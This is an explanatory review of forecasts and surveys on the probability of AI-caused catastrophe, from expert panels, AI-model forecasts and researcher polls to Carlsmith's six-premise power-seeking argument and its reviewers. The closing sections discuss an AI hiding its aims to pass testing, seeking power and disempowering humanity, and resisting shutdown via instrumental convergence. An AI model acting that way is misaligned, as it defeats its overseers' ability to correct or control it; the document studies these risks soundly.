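| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 up to 2030 and by 5 over the longer periods. Experts who gave reasons mostly agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

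The overall number depends on how likely a person thinks each scenario is. Suppose two forecasters both accept 2% and 10% for 2100 and treat slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. If the first thinks rapid progress 10% likely and the second thinks it 90% likely, their overall estimates are

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8% and 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%.

They would publish numbers more than threefold apart while agreeing completely about how dangerous each kind of progress is.

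The same sum can run backwards, from the overall number to the weight *w* that someone must be putting on rapid progress. For 2100,

10% × *w* + 2% × (1 − *w*) = 5%, so *w* = 37.5%.

The 2050 figures imply a weight of 25%, and the 2030 figures imply 24%. These weights ought to be identical, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 for both deadlines. They differ partly because the medians can come from different people and because progress could fall between slow and rapid. They are still a rough sign that the panel's overall medians reflect a real but less than even chance of rapid progress.

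The panel may be underestimating the chance of rapid AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. A panellist who became certain of rapid progress would raise their probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 from 5% to 10%, if their estimate conditional on rapid progress stayed the same.

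It is hard to tell whether experts have become more or less worried since 2022. The tournament's AI experts gave 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100 for the same size of catastrophe, and the panel's figures for the later dates are less than half as high. But the panel's 2030 forecast covered only about four and a half years, while the tournament's covered more than eight, and the panel's risk per year over that period is about one and a half times the tournament experts'. The panel also recruited different people, and the tournament had only about 30 AI experts, many with ties to effective altruism.

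In 2026, superforecasters were more worried than experts about at least one outcome. Their median probability of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage was 70%, compared with the experts' 62% and the public's 35%. A forecaster can expect serious accidents and still doubt that AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause kills more than 10% of people by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%.

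### Forecasts by AI systems

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems make the forecasts. It uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on an AI capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI, with at most one from each model family. The first four were Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. According to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline forecast is the median of the four, and the process repeats every week.

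On 10 September 2026, the models' median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. A catastrophe again means the death of at least 10% of people, but AI must be the "proximate cause", which might exclude some disasters that people cause with AI's help. The models' median is not far above the panel's 0.3% for 2030, but it is three times the panel's figure for 2050 and about two and a half times for 2100.

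The models disagreed less than the human forecasters did. For 2050, Opus 5 gave the lowest probability, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra the highest, 7.5%. Opus 5 was well below the other three. The median, 6%, is the average of the middle two forecasts, and neither was above 7.5%, so both must have been at least 4.5%.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives a lower AIRO figure for 2050, less than 5%. The weekly updates could explain the difference, although Harford's 8.5% figure for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is the same as at launch.

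AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. The models forecast the best score on Epoch AI's index six months ahead, then assume a score they had given only a 25% chance of exceeding. Under that assumption, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. The panel's twelvefold difference is far larger, but it reflects a different kind of AI by 2030 rather than only six months of somewhat faster progress.

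The main argument for taking these forecasts seriously is that AI systems have become very good at forecasting. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this extends to other kinds. Alexander's first example is conditional forecasts, which AIRO uses. The question of whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100 is also very unlike the questions that can show whether a forecaster is accurate, which is as much a problem for the models as for the superforecasters.

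AIRO also forecasts smaller harms from AI incidents, cyberattacks and epidemics, which could provide feedback sooner. Harford suggests that people might learn something about the larger risks from these. Accuracy on the smaller harms would be some reason to trust the models on catastrophe, although small accidents may have different causes from an event that kills hundreds of millions of people.

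The models' forecasts are also unlikely to be independent of the human ones. The models can search the web, where the tournament's results and the expert panel's medians are easy to find, and they have probably learned from years of published arguments about AI risk. Their 12.3% forecast for 2100 may be close to the 12% from the tournament's AI experts partly because both groups drew on the same material.

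## Surveys of AI researchers and AI safety specialists

Respondents to a survey of AI researchers spend about fifteen minutes on it and mostly work on something other than forecasting, whereas the forecasting panels recruited people willing to spend hours or months on predictions. A survey can therefore reach far more of the field, but each person gives the questions less thought. Katja Grace led the best-known series of these surveys at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The October 2023 round drew 2,778 respondents, more than any earlier survey of AI researchers.

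### What AI Impacts asked in 2023

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It found email addresses for 20,066 people, 92% of the total, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. In a pilot, it offered payment to 1,003 people and nothing to another 1,003. Payment brought in more responses, so it then offered $50 to everyone. About 15% of the people it reached answered at least one question, and 95% of those finished the survey.

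Nearly all respondents (2,704) answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines would exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five kinds of outcome.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as fast-growing human flourishing | 10% | 23% |
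| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

Each respondent also received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed only in the cause specified and whether they included a deadline.

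| Cause named | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

On the long-run question, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and one in ten gave at least 25%.

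Most respondents answered two questions about very bad outcomes, and their answers don't fit together well. The mean was 9% for extremely bad outcomes, but about 16.6% across the three extinction questions combined. If anything, the 9% should be the higher figure, because that question assumed human-level machines would exist and covered every extremely bad outcome. Someone could consistently give both answers if they don't think losing control would be extremely bad. The five answer boxes may also have encouraged people to spread their probability around, leaving less for the last box.

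### Why the means are so much higher than the medians

On the first extinction question, the mean is more than three times the median. Half of the respondents gave 5% or less, so that half can contribute at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%. The other half must supply the remaining 13.7 points, which means that their answers averaged at least

13.7% / 0.5 ≈ 27%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, which is larger than the mean. This often happens when most answers are small and some are very large.

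The long-run question has the same pattern at both ends, with some researchers nearly certain of an extremely good future and others nearly certain of an extremely bad one. Each person's five answers had to add up to 100%, so the five means do too, but the medians add up to only 75%. More than half of the missing 25 points come from the "extremely good" outcome, where the mean is 13 points above the median.

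On the long-run question, about 42% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability below 5%. At most 36% can have given it exactly zero, because 64% gave a non-zero probability to both the best and the worst outcomes.

The spread of answers to the extinction questions gives a rough idea of how many researchers gave very low probabilities. On the first question, the 25th and 75th percentiles were 19 points apart. The 25th percentile can't be above the median of 5%, so the 75th must lie between 19% and 24%. People usually answer in round numbers, so the most likely pair is 1% and 20%, which would mean that about a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less. On the question with a 100-year deadline, the percentiles were 19.9 points apart, which suggests 0.1% and 20%. The deadline may therefore have made a large difference to the answers of the least worried researchers, even though the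 median stayed at 5%.

Round numbers also exaggerate the effect of asking about loss of control. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the share of people giving at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%. Few people answer between 5% and 10%, so once that share passes one half, the median jumps straight from one round number to the other. The difference between the two means, 3.2 points, is a better measure of the effect. It is probably not due to chance, because its standard error is only

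√(23² / 1321 + 26² / 661) ≈ 1.2 points.

The means with and without the 100-year deadline differ by 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.1, so this difference could be due to chance.

### Earlier rounds, and the missing 2024 results

AI Impacts first asked the long-run question in 2016. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023.

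The 2022 round had 738 respondents from two conferences, 17% of those contacted. Only 149 answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment, with a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7%. The question about loss of control had 162 answers, with a median of 10% and a mean of 20.5%. These medians and means are close to those of 2023. But the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% between the two rounds, and the share of respondents giving it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The change in conferences doesn't seem to explain these drops, because in 2023 the researchers from the original two conferences had much the same opinions as everyone else.

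In 2022, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2060, and in 2023 they moved that date to 2047. Their answers about extinction barely changed, even though the earlier date left less time to prepare and ChatGPT's release between the two surveys had led to a year of intense public argument about AI risk.

Surveys by other researchers have given less stable results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that in 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers who had published at the same two conferences about the same five outcomes, and the median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. A 2022 survey asked computational linguistics researchers whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% of the 327 respondents agreed. Only about 5% of the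 target group responded, and someone who agrees that such a catastrophe is plausible could assign it almost any probability above zero.

AI Impacts ran another survey round in 2024. In October 2025 Grace said the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts had not posted any on its blog as of January 2026.

### Who answers

Grace replied to the main criticisms of the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Some of the criticisms are misreadings. AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, and 95% of all respondents answered the version they got. Only about a quarter answered the version with the 100-year deadline, which can be misread as most people skipping the subject.

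A more serious worry is that people who fear AI were more willing to take part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. People could see at most three pages of questions before they had to answer one, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Some recipients might have recognised Grace's name or the organisation's links with the AI safety community, but when Grace tried different logos and affiliations in 2022, response rates didn't change systematically.

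AI Impacts also asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. About 10% chose the highest answer, "a great deal", which Grace treats as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents from the AI safety community. Even if all of them had given a high probability of an extremely bad outcome, the median without them would still be 5%. It would fall at the 45th percentile of the full sample, and only 42% of all respondents gave less than 5%.

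The opposite bias is harder to rule out. Some researchers may refuse to take part because they think the risk is imaginary and don't want to publicize it. Grace asked people who declined the 2024 survey for their reasons. Of the twelve who replied, two objected partly to the possible effects of such research, one because it could encourage a slowdown of AI and the other because it might draw attention away from present-day problems. Taken at face value, this tiny informal poll would suggest that roughly 10% of nonrespondents stayed away because of their opinions. Grace thinks the true share is probably lower, and that even 10% would have little effect on the results.

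The arithmetic supports Grace, though with little room to spare. Suppose that 10% of the people who didn't answer would have given extremely bad outcomes less than 5%, and that everyone else who didn't answer resembles the people who did. The first group makes up 8.5% of everyone contacted, so the share of the whole field giving less than 5% would be

8.5% + 0.422 × 91.5% ≈ 47%.

That is still under half, so the median would remain 5%. But the median would fall below 5% if the first group made up more than about 16% of those who didn't answer, and a poll of twelve people is too small to distinguish 10% from 16%.

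Known differences between groups could bias the results in either direction. Women were 66% as likely to take part as the average researcher and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They make up only about a tenth of the field, so their lower participation has little effect on the results. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part, but 59% of them gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among those with 20 or more years in their current field, the share was 48%, so that group's median was just below 5%.

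The funding came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace replies that such surveys are easy to fund, so there is little reason to please funders, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. A better safeguard is that AI Impacts has published the questions and anonymised answers, so anyone can check the figures.

### Little thought, and small numbers

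Respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little", and so had at most discussed it a few times, had the same median on the extinction questions as respondents overall, 5%. Grace uses this to show that the headline figure doesn't come from committed worriers. We would also expect the same median if 5% were the natural way to write "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

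Grace doesn't claim that the forecasts are accurate, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. Grace values them partly because they refute the common belief that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which a median of 3% would do about as well as one of 8%. Grace also argues that governments have to guess about the future anyway when they decide whether to regulate or speed up a technology, and that thousands of informed guesses are better than one official's unspoken one. That seems right, but it only shows that the answers are worth having, and does little to help a reader who needs to choose between 1% and 10%.

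The critics also suspect that people who write 5% mean something far smaller. They cite the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of college graduates, whose median for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million in the second format. Grace finds it hard to see how this could happen to AI researchers. Someone who really believed 0.0001% and wanted to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. If 5% meant something tiny, it is also unclear what the many answers of 10%, 20% and 50% would mean.

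But the college graduates did make the jump that Grace finds implausible. The stronger reply is that nobody knows which of their two answers was closer to what they believed. Grace also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the social impacts of advanced AI give slightly higher numbers than the rest. If seeing more examples of unlikely events lowered people's estimates, these researchers should give lower numbers. The comparison is suggestive, but people who already find AI dangerous are also more likely to think about it a lot.

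AI researchers' answers to other questions are sensitive to wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. The answer format also mattered. Respondents who gave a year for each of several probabilities put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of several years put it 34 years away. The extinction medians of 5%, 10% and 5% look surprisingly steady by comparison, perhaps because people use only a few round numbers for unlikely events.

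AI Impacts added disempowerment to the question because it cares about any outcome that effectively ends humanity's future. Grace considers it a real weakness that nobody knows how much of the probability is for extinction. Some respondents wrote in other dangers, and Grace's impression is that AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. A newspaper that reports a "5% chance of human extinction" is therefore overstating what the median researcher said, possibly by a lot.

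### What researchers worry about most

As a group, the researchers who gave these probabilities did not regard extinction as the main problem with AI. AI Impacts asked them how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. False information such as deepfakes came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because it has the wrong goals came seventh when ranked by how many people chose "extreme". The survey also found that 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A good outcome seemed more likely than a bad one to 68%, though nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%.

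A team at University College London surveyed even more researchers in the summer of 2024 (4,260, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 2025). The survey asked what worried them most about AI and did not ask for a probability of extinction. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concluded from the answers that most researchers are not preoccupied with an existential threat. Grace criticises the survey because only 4% of the people contacted took part and the team left out a fifth of the completed responses.

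The two surveys' findings are compatible. A researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because misinformation is already here.

AI researchers may have become keener on slowing AI down. In 2023, AI Impacts asked them what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of surveyed AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems. But the questions differed, and someone could welcome fast AI progress in general while still wanting the largest models held back.

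Readers also can't infer a person's probability of catastrophe from their support for a slowdown. Someone who thinks extinction is 1% likely might support a slowdown because they consider that risk far too high to accept for a few years' head start, while someone who puts it at 20% might oppose one because they expect less careful developers to ignore it.

### AI safety specialists in 2026

People who work full-time on catastrophic risks give much higher numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

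The lowest answer at the summit was therefore the same as the median AI researcher's. Nine attendees, or 15%, gave 70% or more. The most similar AI Impacts question has a 100-year deadline. About three-quarters of the researchers answered it with 20% or less, while three-quarters of the summit attendees gave 14% or more on their own survey. Rapid AI progress in the more than two years between the surveys might explain some of the gap, but the 2021 surveys described below suggest that specialists were already more worried than other researchers.

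The organisers' question didn't mention AI, so the 25% covers every cause. Most attendees presumably had AI in mind, but one wrote that most of their probability came from dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The probability from AI alone must therefore be somewhat lower than 25%.

Attendees also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One didn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if today's humans were gone. Another excluded the case where people deliberately hand over to a successor species that shares many of their values. A third put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was quite likely and might not make the future bad, so most of that person's headline number is for an outcome that may not be a catastrophe. Another asked how much control most people have over their lives even now.

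Differences in when attendees expect AGI explain little of their disagreement about risk. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and the median attendee gave it a 50% chance by 2033. Those who expected it sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, which when squared implies that timing accounts for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. The attendees mostly disagree about what will happen once AGI exists, as the superforecasters and AI experts did in the 2022 tournament.

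### The dispute over who was invited

Several readers objected to treating the attendees as representative of AI safety. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, and had given them memos to read by leading proponents of those ideas. The organisers then polled them, this reader said, and presented the results as what the field's leaders think. The same reader guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of the thinking on extinction-level risks and AI safety.

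An organiser accepted that a meeting about existential risk would select for people who believe in it, but thought the memos had less effect. Attendees had voted on which memos to feature, and many had probably filled in the survey before reading any. The argument about memos applies more to the part of the survey that asked where the field should direct its resources, because some of the most popular memos were about people using AI to seize power. It's less clear that the memos would have changed anyone's probability of extinction by 2100.

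Another commenter listed five groups that the usual description of the field leaves out, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, where Yudkowsky works), campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, and people around Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Inviting more people from the missing groups might add high and low estimates without moving the median much, because MIRI and the pause campaigners would probably raise it and academic researchers would probably lower it.

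A simpler objection is that people become leaders in AI safety only after concluding that AI is dangerous. Those who think the risk is one in a million choose other careers. Some people who worry only about present-day harms call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The 25% therefore fairly reflects what these specialists think, but it is weak evidence about the size of the risk. The same objection applies to any specialist field, since people who doubt that a disease matters seldom study it, but medical researchers can check their beliefs against patients.

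Learning about the subject may also make people more worried. In one survey of AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with concepts like this. But this pattern would appear whether knowledge causes worry or worry leads people to read more. To separate the two, someone would need to ask researchers how worried they are before and after they study the arguments. The 2023 study of sceptical and worried forecasters suggests that hearing the arguments doesn't by itself change people's level of worry much, at least for people who have already taken a side.

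### Two surveys of specialists in 2021

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed people who researched long-term questions about AI at organisations including MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety. The median answer was 20%. He also asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30%.

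The second question's results depended heavily on where people worked.

| Affiliation | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% |
| None stated | 17 | 35% | 45% |
| All others | 22 | 26% | 28% |
| Everyone | 44 | 30% | 40% |

The mean would have been about 35% without the five respondents who gave MIRI as their employer. Some respondents who stated no affiliation may also have worked there.

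Another team surveyed many of the same organisations as Bensinger at about the same time and got much lower estimates. Its 75 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, and a median of 5% for one within 50 years. The team's definition also covered people misusing AI, so its estimates should have been higher than Bensinger's. Only one of the 43 respondents who stated an affiliation was from MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. The team also invited people from organisations that don't mainly work on advanced AI.

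The answer format may also have affected the results. Bensinger let people write any number, while the other team offered a list that began at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but two above 90%. Bensinger argued that this makes low answers seem more normal. Some of Bensinger's respondents had followed an online discussion in which Bensinger gave a high probability, and may have shifted their answers towards it. The two surveys covered overlapping groups of specialists, but their results differed by a factor of two or three. There are several plausible reasons for the difference, and no way to say how much each contributed.

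Bensinger's survey came out of a disagreement over whether specialists hide how worried they are. Most estimates that individuals had published by then were lower than the survey's results. Bensinger thought that people who give high numbers in public risk sounding like doomsday prophets, while a low but worrying number sounds sober. One commenter agreed, having noticed that they gave lower numbers in conversation when they expected high ones to put the listener off. Another was unconvinced because three earlier surveys, also anonymous, had produced lower numbers than Bensinger's.

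The 2021 and 2026 surveys covered different people and different outcomes, so their results don't show whether specialists have become more worried. Bensinger's median of 30% was for any drastic loss of the future's value because AI systems failed to do what people intended, with no deadline. The summit's median of 25% was for a narrower outcome, extinction or disempowerment by 2100, but from any cause. In both years, specialists disagreed with each other about as much as with other AI researchers. At the summit, answers of 5% and 25% were a factor of five apart, the same as the gap between the median researcher and the median attendee, and some attendees gave 95%.

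## Estimates built from multi-step arguments

Survey respondents rarely explain their numbers. A few researchers have published an argument with a probability for each step, so a reader who disagrees with one step can change it and recalculate. The model-uncertainty correction was designed for estimates like these, because the final number is no more reliable than the argument behind it. The most detailed of these estimates is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy.

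Carlsmith's argument is about capable, strategically aware planners, which he calls APS systems. Power would be useful to such a system for almost any goal, so one with the wrong goals might try to take power from people. His report estimates the probability that this ends in existential catastrophe by 2070.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

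| Premise | What it claims will be true by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
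| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for timelines comes from forecasts of AI progress that the report doesn't discuss. On incentives, Carlsmith expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks, but gives a 20% chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do most of the work instead.

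Carlsmith puts alignment difficulty at just 40% because a system needs to be safe only in the situations it actually meets. He also expects testing to catch many problems, and liability and regulation to put developers off risky systems. An AI could hide its aims to get through testing, but he considers this a fairly specific behaviour and isn't sure how common it would be.

If dangerous systems look attractive, Carlsmith thinks the less careful developers will probably use them and others will feel pressure to follow. The main reasons to doubt that this leads to $1 trillion of damage are that smaller accidents would come first as warnings, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to avoid such an expensive mistake. Even $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far less than the loss of all human power, so Carlsmith gives disempowerment a 40% probability.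 Carlsmith admits to not having thought much about the last premise.

Carlsmith treats his 5% result as rough. Low-end and high-end probabilities for the premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He also tried to allow for two doubts: that very specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he discusses AI catastrophe with are already worried about it. The 5% is therefore based on the argument but already includes some of the caution of an overall judgement.

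In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%. The note gives no reasons and no new probabilities for the premises, but it is easy to see what would be enough. If timelines and incentives were both certain, the other four numbers would give

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%.

Doubling the probability of the disempowerment premise to 80% and leaving the other premises unchanged would raise the overall estimate to 10.3%. Carlsmith told one reviewer that he was thinking of changing this premise, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage might well be able to take over completely.

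### Twelve reviewers, from 0.00002% to more than 77%

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review a draft and give their own probabilities. Twelve let it publish their answers, two of them anonymously.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall, by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
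| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | No answer | >80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | No answer | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
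| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | >77% |

Soares works at MIRI and in 2025 co-wrote a book predicting that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In his review, he mainly answered a three-premise version of the argument. The six numbers in the table are quick guesses from that review, and they multiply to 69%.

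The highest overall estimate is nearly four million times the lowest, but half of the reviewers gave 2% or less and half gave 3.5% or more, so Carlsmith's 5% is close to the middle. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the report for the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, later adjusted to about 4%.

Thorstad and Soares nearly agree on when APS systems will be possible and whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Soares's probability is 900 times Thorstad's for the alignment difficulty premise and 190 times for the disempowerment premise. The other four premises together account for only a factor of 18. Garfinkel and Kokotajlo also differ most on alignment difficulty, by a factor of five, followed by disempowerment and timelines.

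Low totals can have different causes. Wallace's 2% is low mostly because he gave timelines only 10%. If APS systems became possible and there were strong incentives to build them, his other answers would imply a 21% chance of disempowerment, twice the 10% that Carlsmith's imply. Rapid AI progress should therefore raise Wallace's estimate a great deal. It would hardly affect Thorstad's, which would stay below 0.0002% even if both timelines and incentives were certain.

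### Why they disagree about alignment and disempowerment

Garfinkel explains his 15% for alignment difficulty in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* with a toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off. Turning it on makes far more journeys possible, so almost any goal the car might have would favour it. Yet a trainer who wants the engine off only has to penalise the car for turning it on. Giving the car more speeds makes the engine more useful without making this training any harder. Power-seeking is therefore not necessarily hard to train away just because most goals favour it.

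Garfinkel also argues that conquering the world is very far from how a helpful assistant behaves. To produce an AI that would do it, training would have to reward clumsy attempts at violence or manipulation along the way, and people would notice. He thinks it is an open question whether making an AI that doesn't kill everyone takes a lot of work, like making a plane that doesn't crash, or very little, like making trousers that don't explode.

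Carlsmith replied that he is less worried about people rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour with bad reasoning behind it. An AI that plans to take power later might behave perfectly during training, and the training would reinforce the plan. This seems to be a gap in the toy-car argument, since the car can't plan. Garfinkel accepted that planning could make AI much more dangerous, but wanted a better analysis of how. Carlsmith agreed that the scenario of an AI behaving well to hide its plans is quite specific, and said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen.

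Thorstad's review asked for a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence on seeking power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) goes further, arguing that none of the leading defences of the idea supports a version strong enough to conclude that AI will disempower humanity. If that is right, it is a good reason to lower the probability of alignment difficulty. But a poorly supported premise can still be true, so an estimate as low as 0.1% also needs a reason to think the premise very unlikely in the first place.

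At the other end of the range, Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thinks people will fail to solve alignment in the short time they will have, between the first team building a sufficiently capable AI and someone deploying one. He doesn't expect alignment to be harder than every problem people have solved.

On disempowerment, Soares argues that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone, so there may be no warning disaster. He also thinks people would fail to act on a warning, as he believes they did with COVID-19, which cost about $10 trillion. Carlsmith finds the pandemic example fairly compelling but points to the strong reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and intense international coordination.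 Soares agrees that this might be enough but thinks such a partial disaster is very unlikely.

### Superforecasters and the same premises

Open Philanthropy later paid for a larger test, recommending a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, to have them review the report and make their own predictions. Twenty-one took part, ten of them classed as AI experts. They first answered alone, then moved to a shared platform where other superforecasters joined them and they could challenge each other. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 and took the median of each person's last forecast.

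| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought the early premises more likely than Carlsmith did, but multiplying their medians for the first four premises gives about a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from power-seeking AI, not far from Carlsmith's 13.5%. They disagree much more about whether the damage would then grow into an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives this a 38% chance, while the superforecasters' medians imply 2%.

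Part of that gap comes from disagreement over whether a future run by AI systems would be a catastrophe. This is largely a moral question, as Carlsmith pointed out, and forecasting skill doesn't help much with it. But replacing the superforecasters' 40% on this question with his 95% raises the product of their estimates only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so most of the disagreement is about whether AI could take over.

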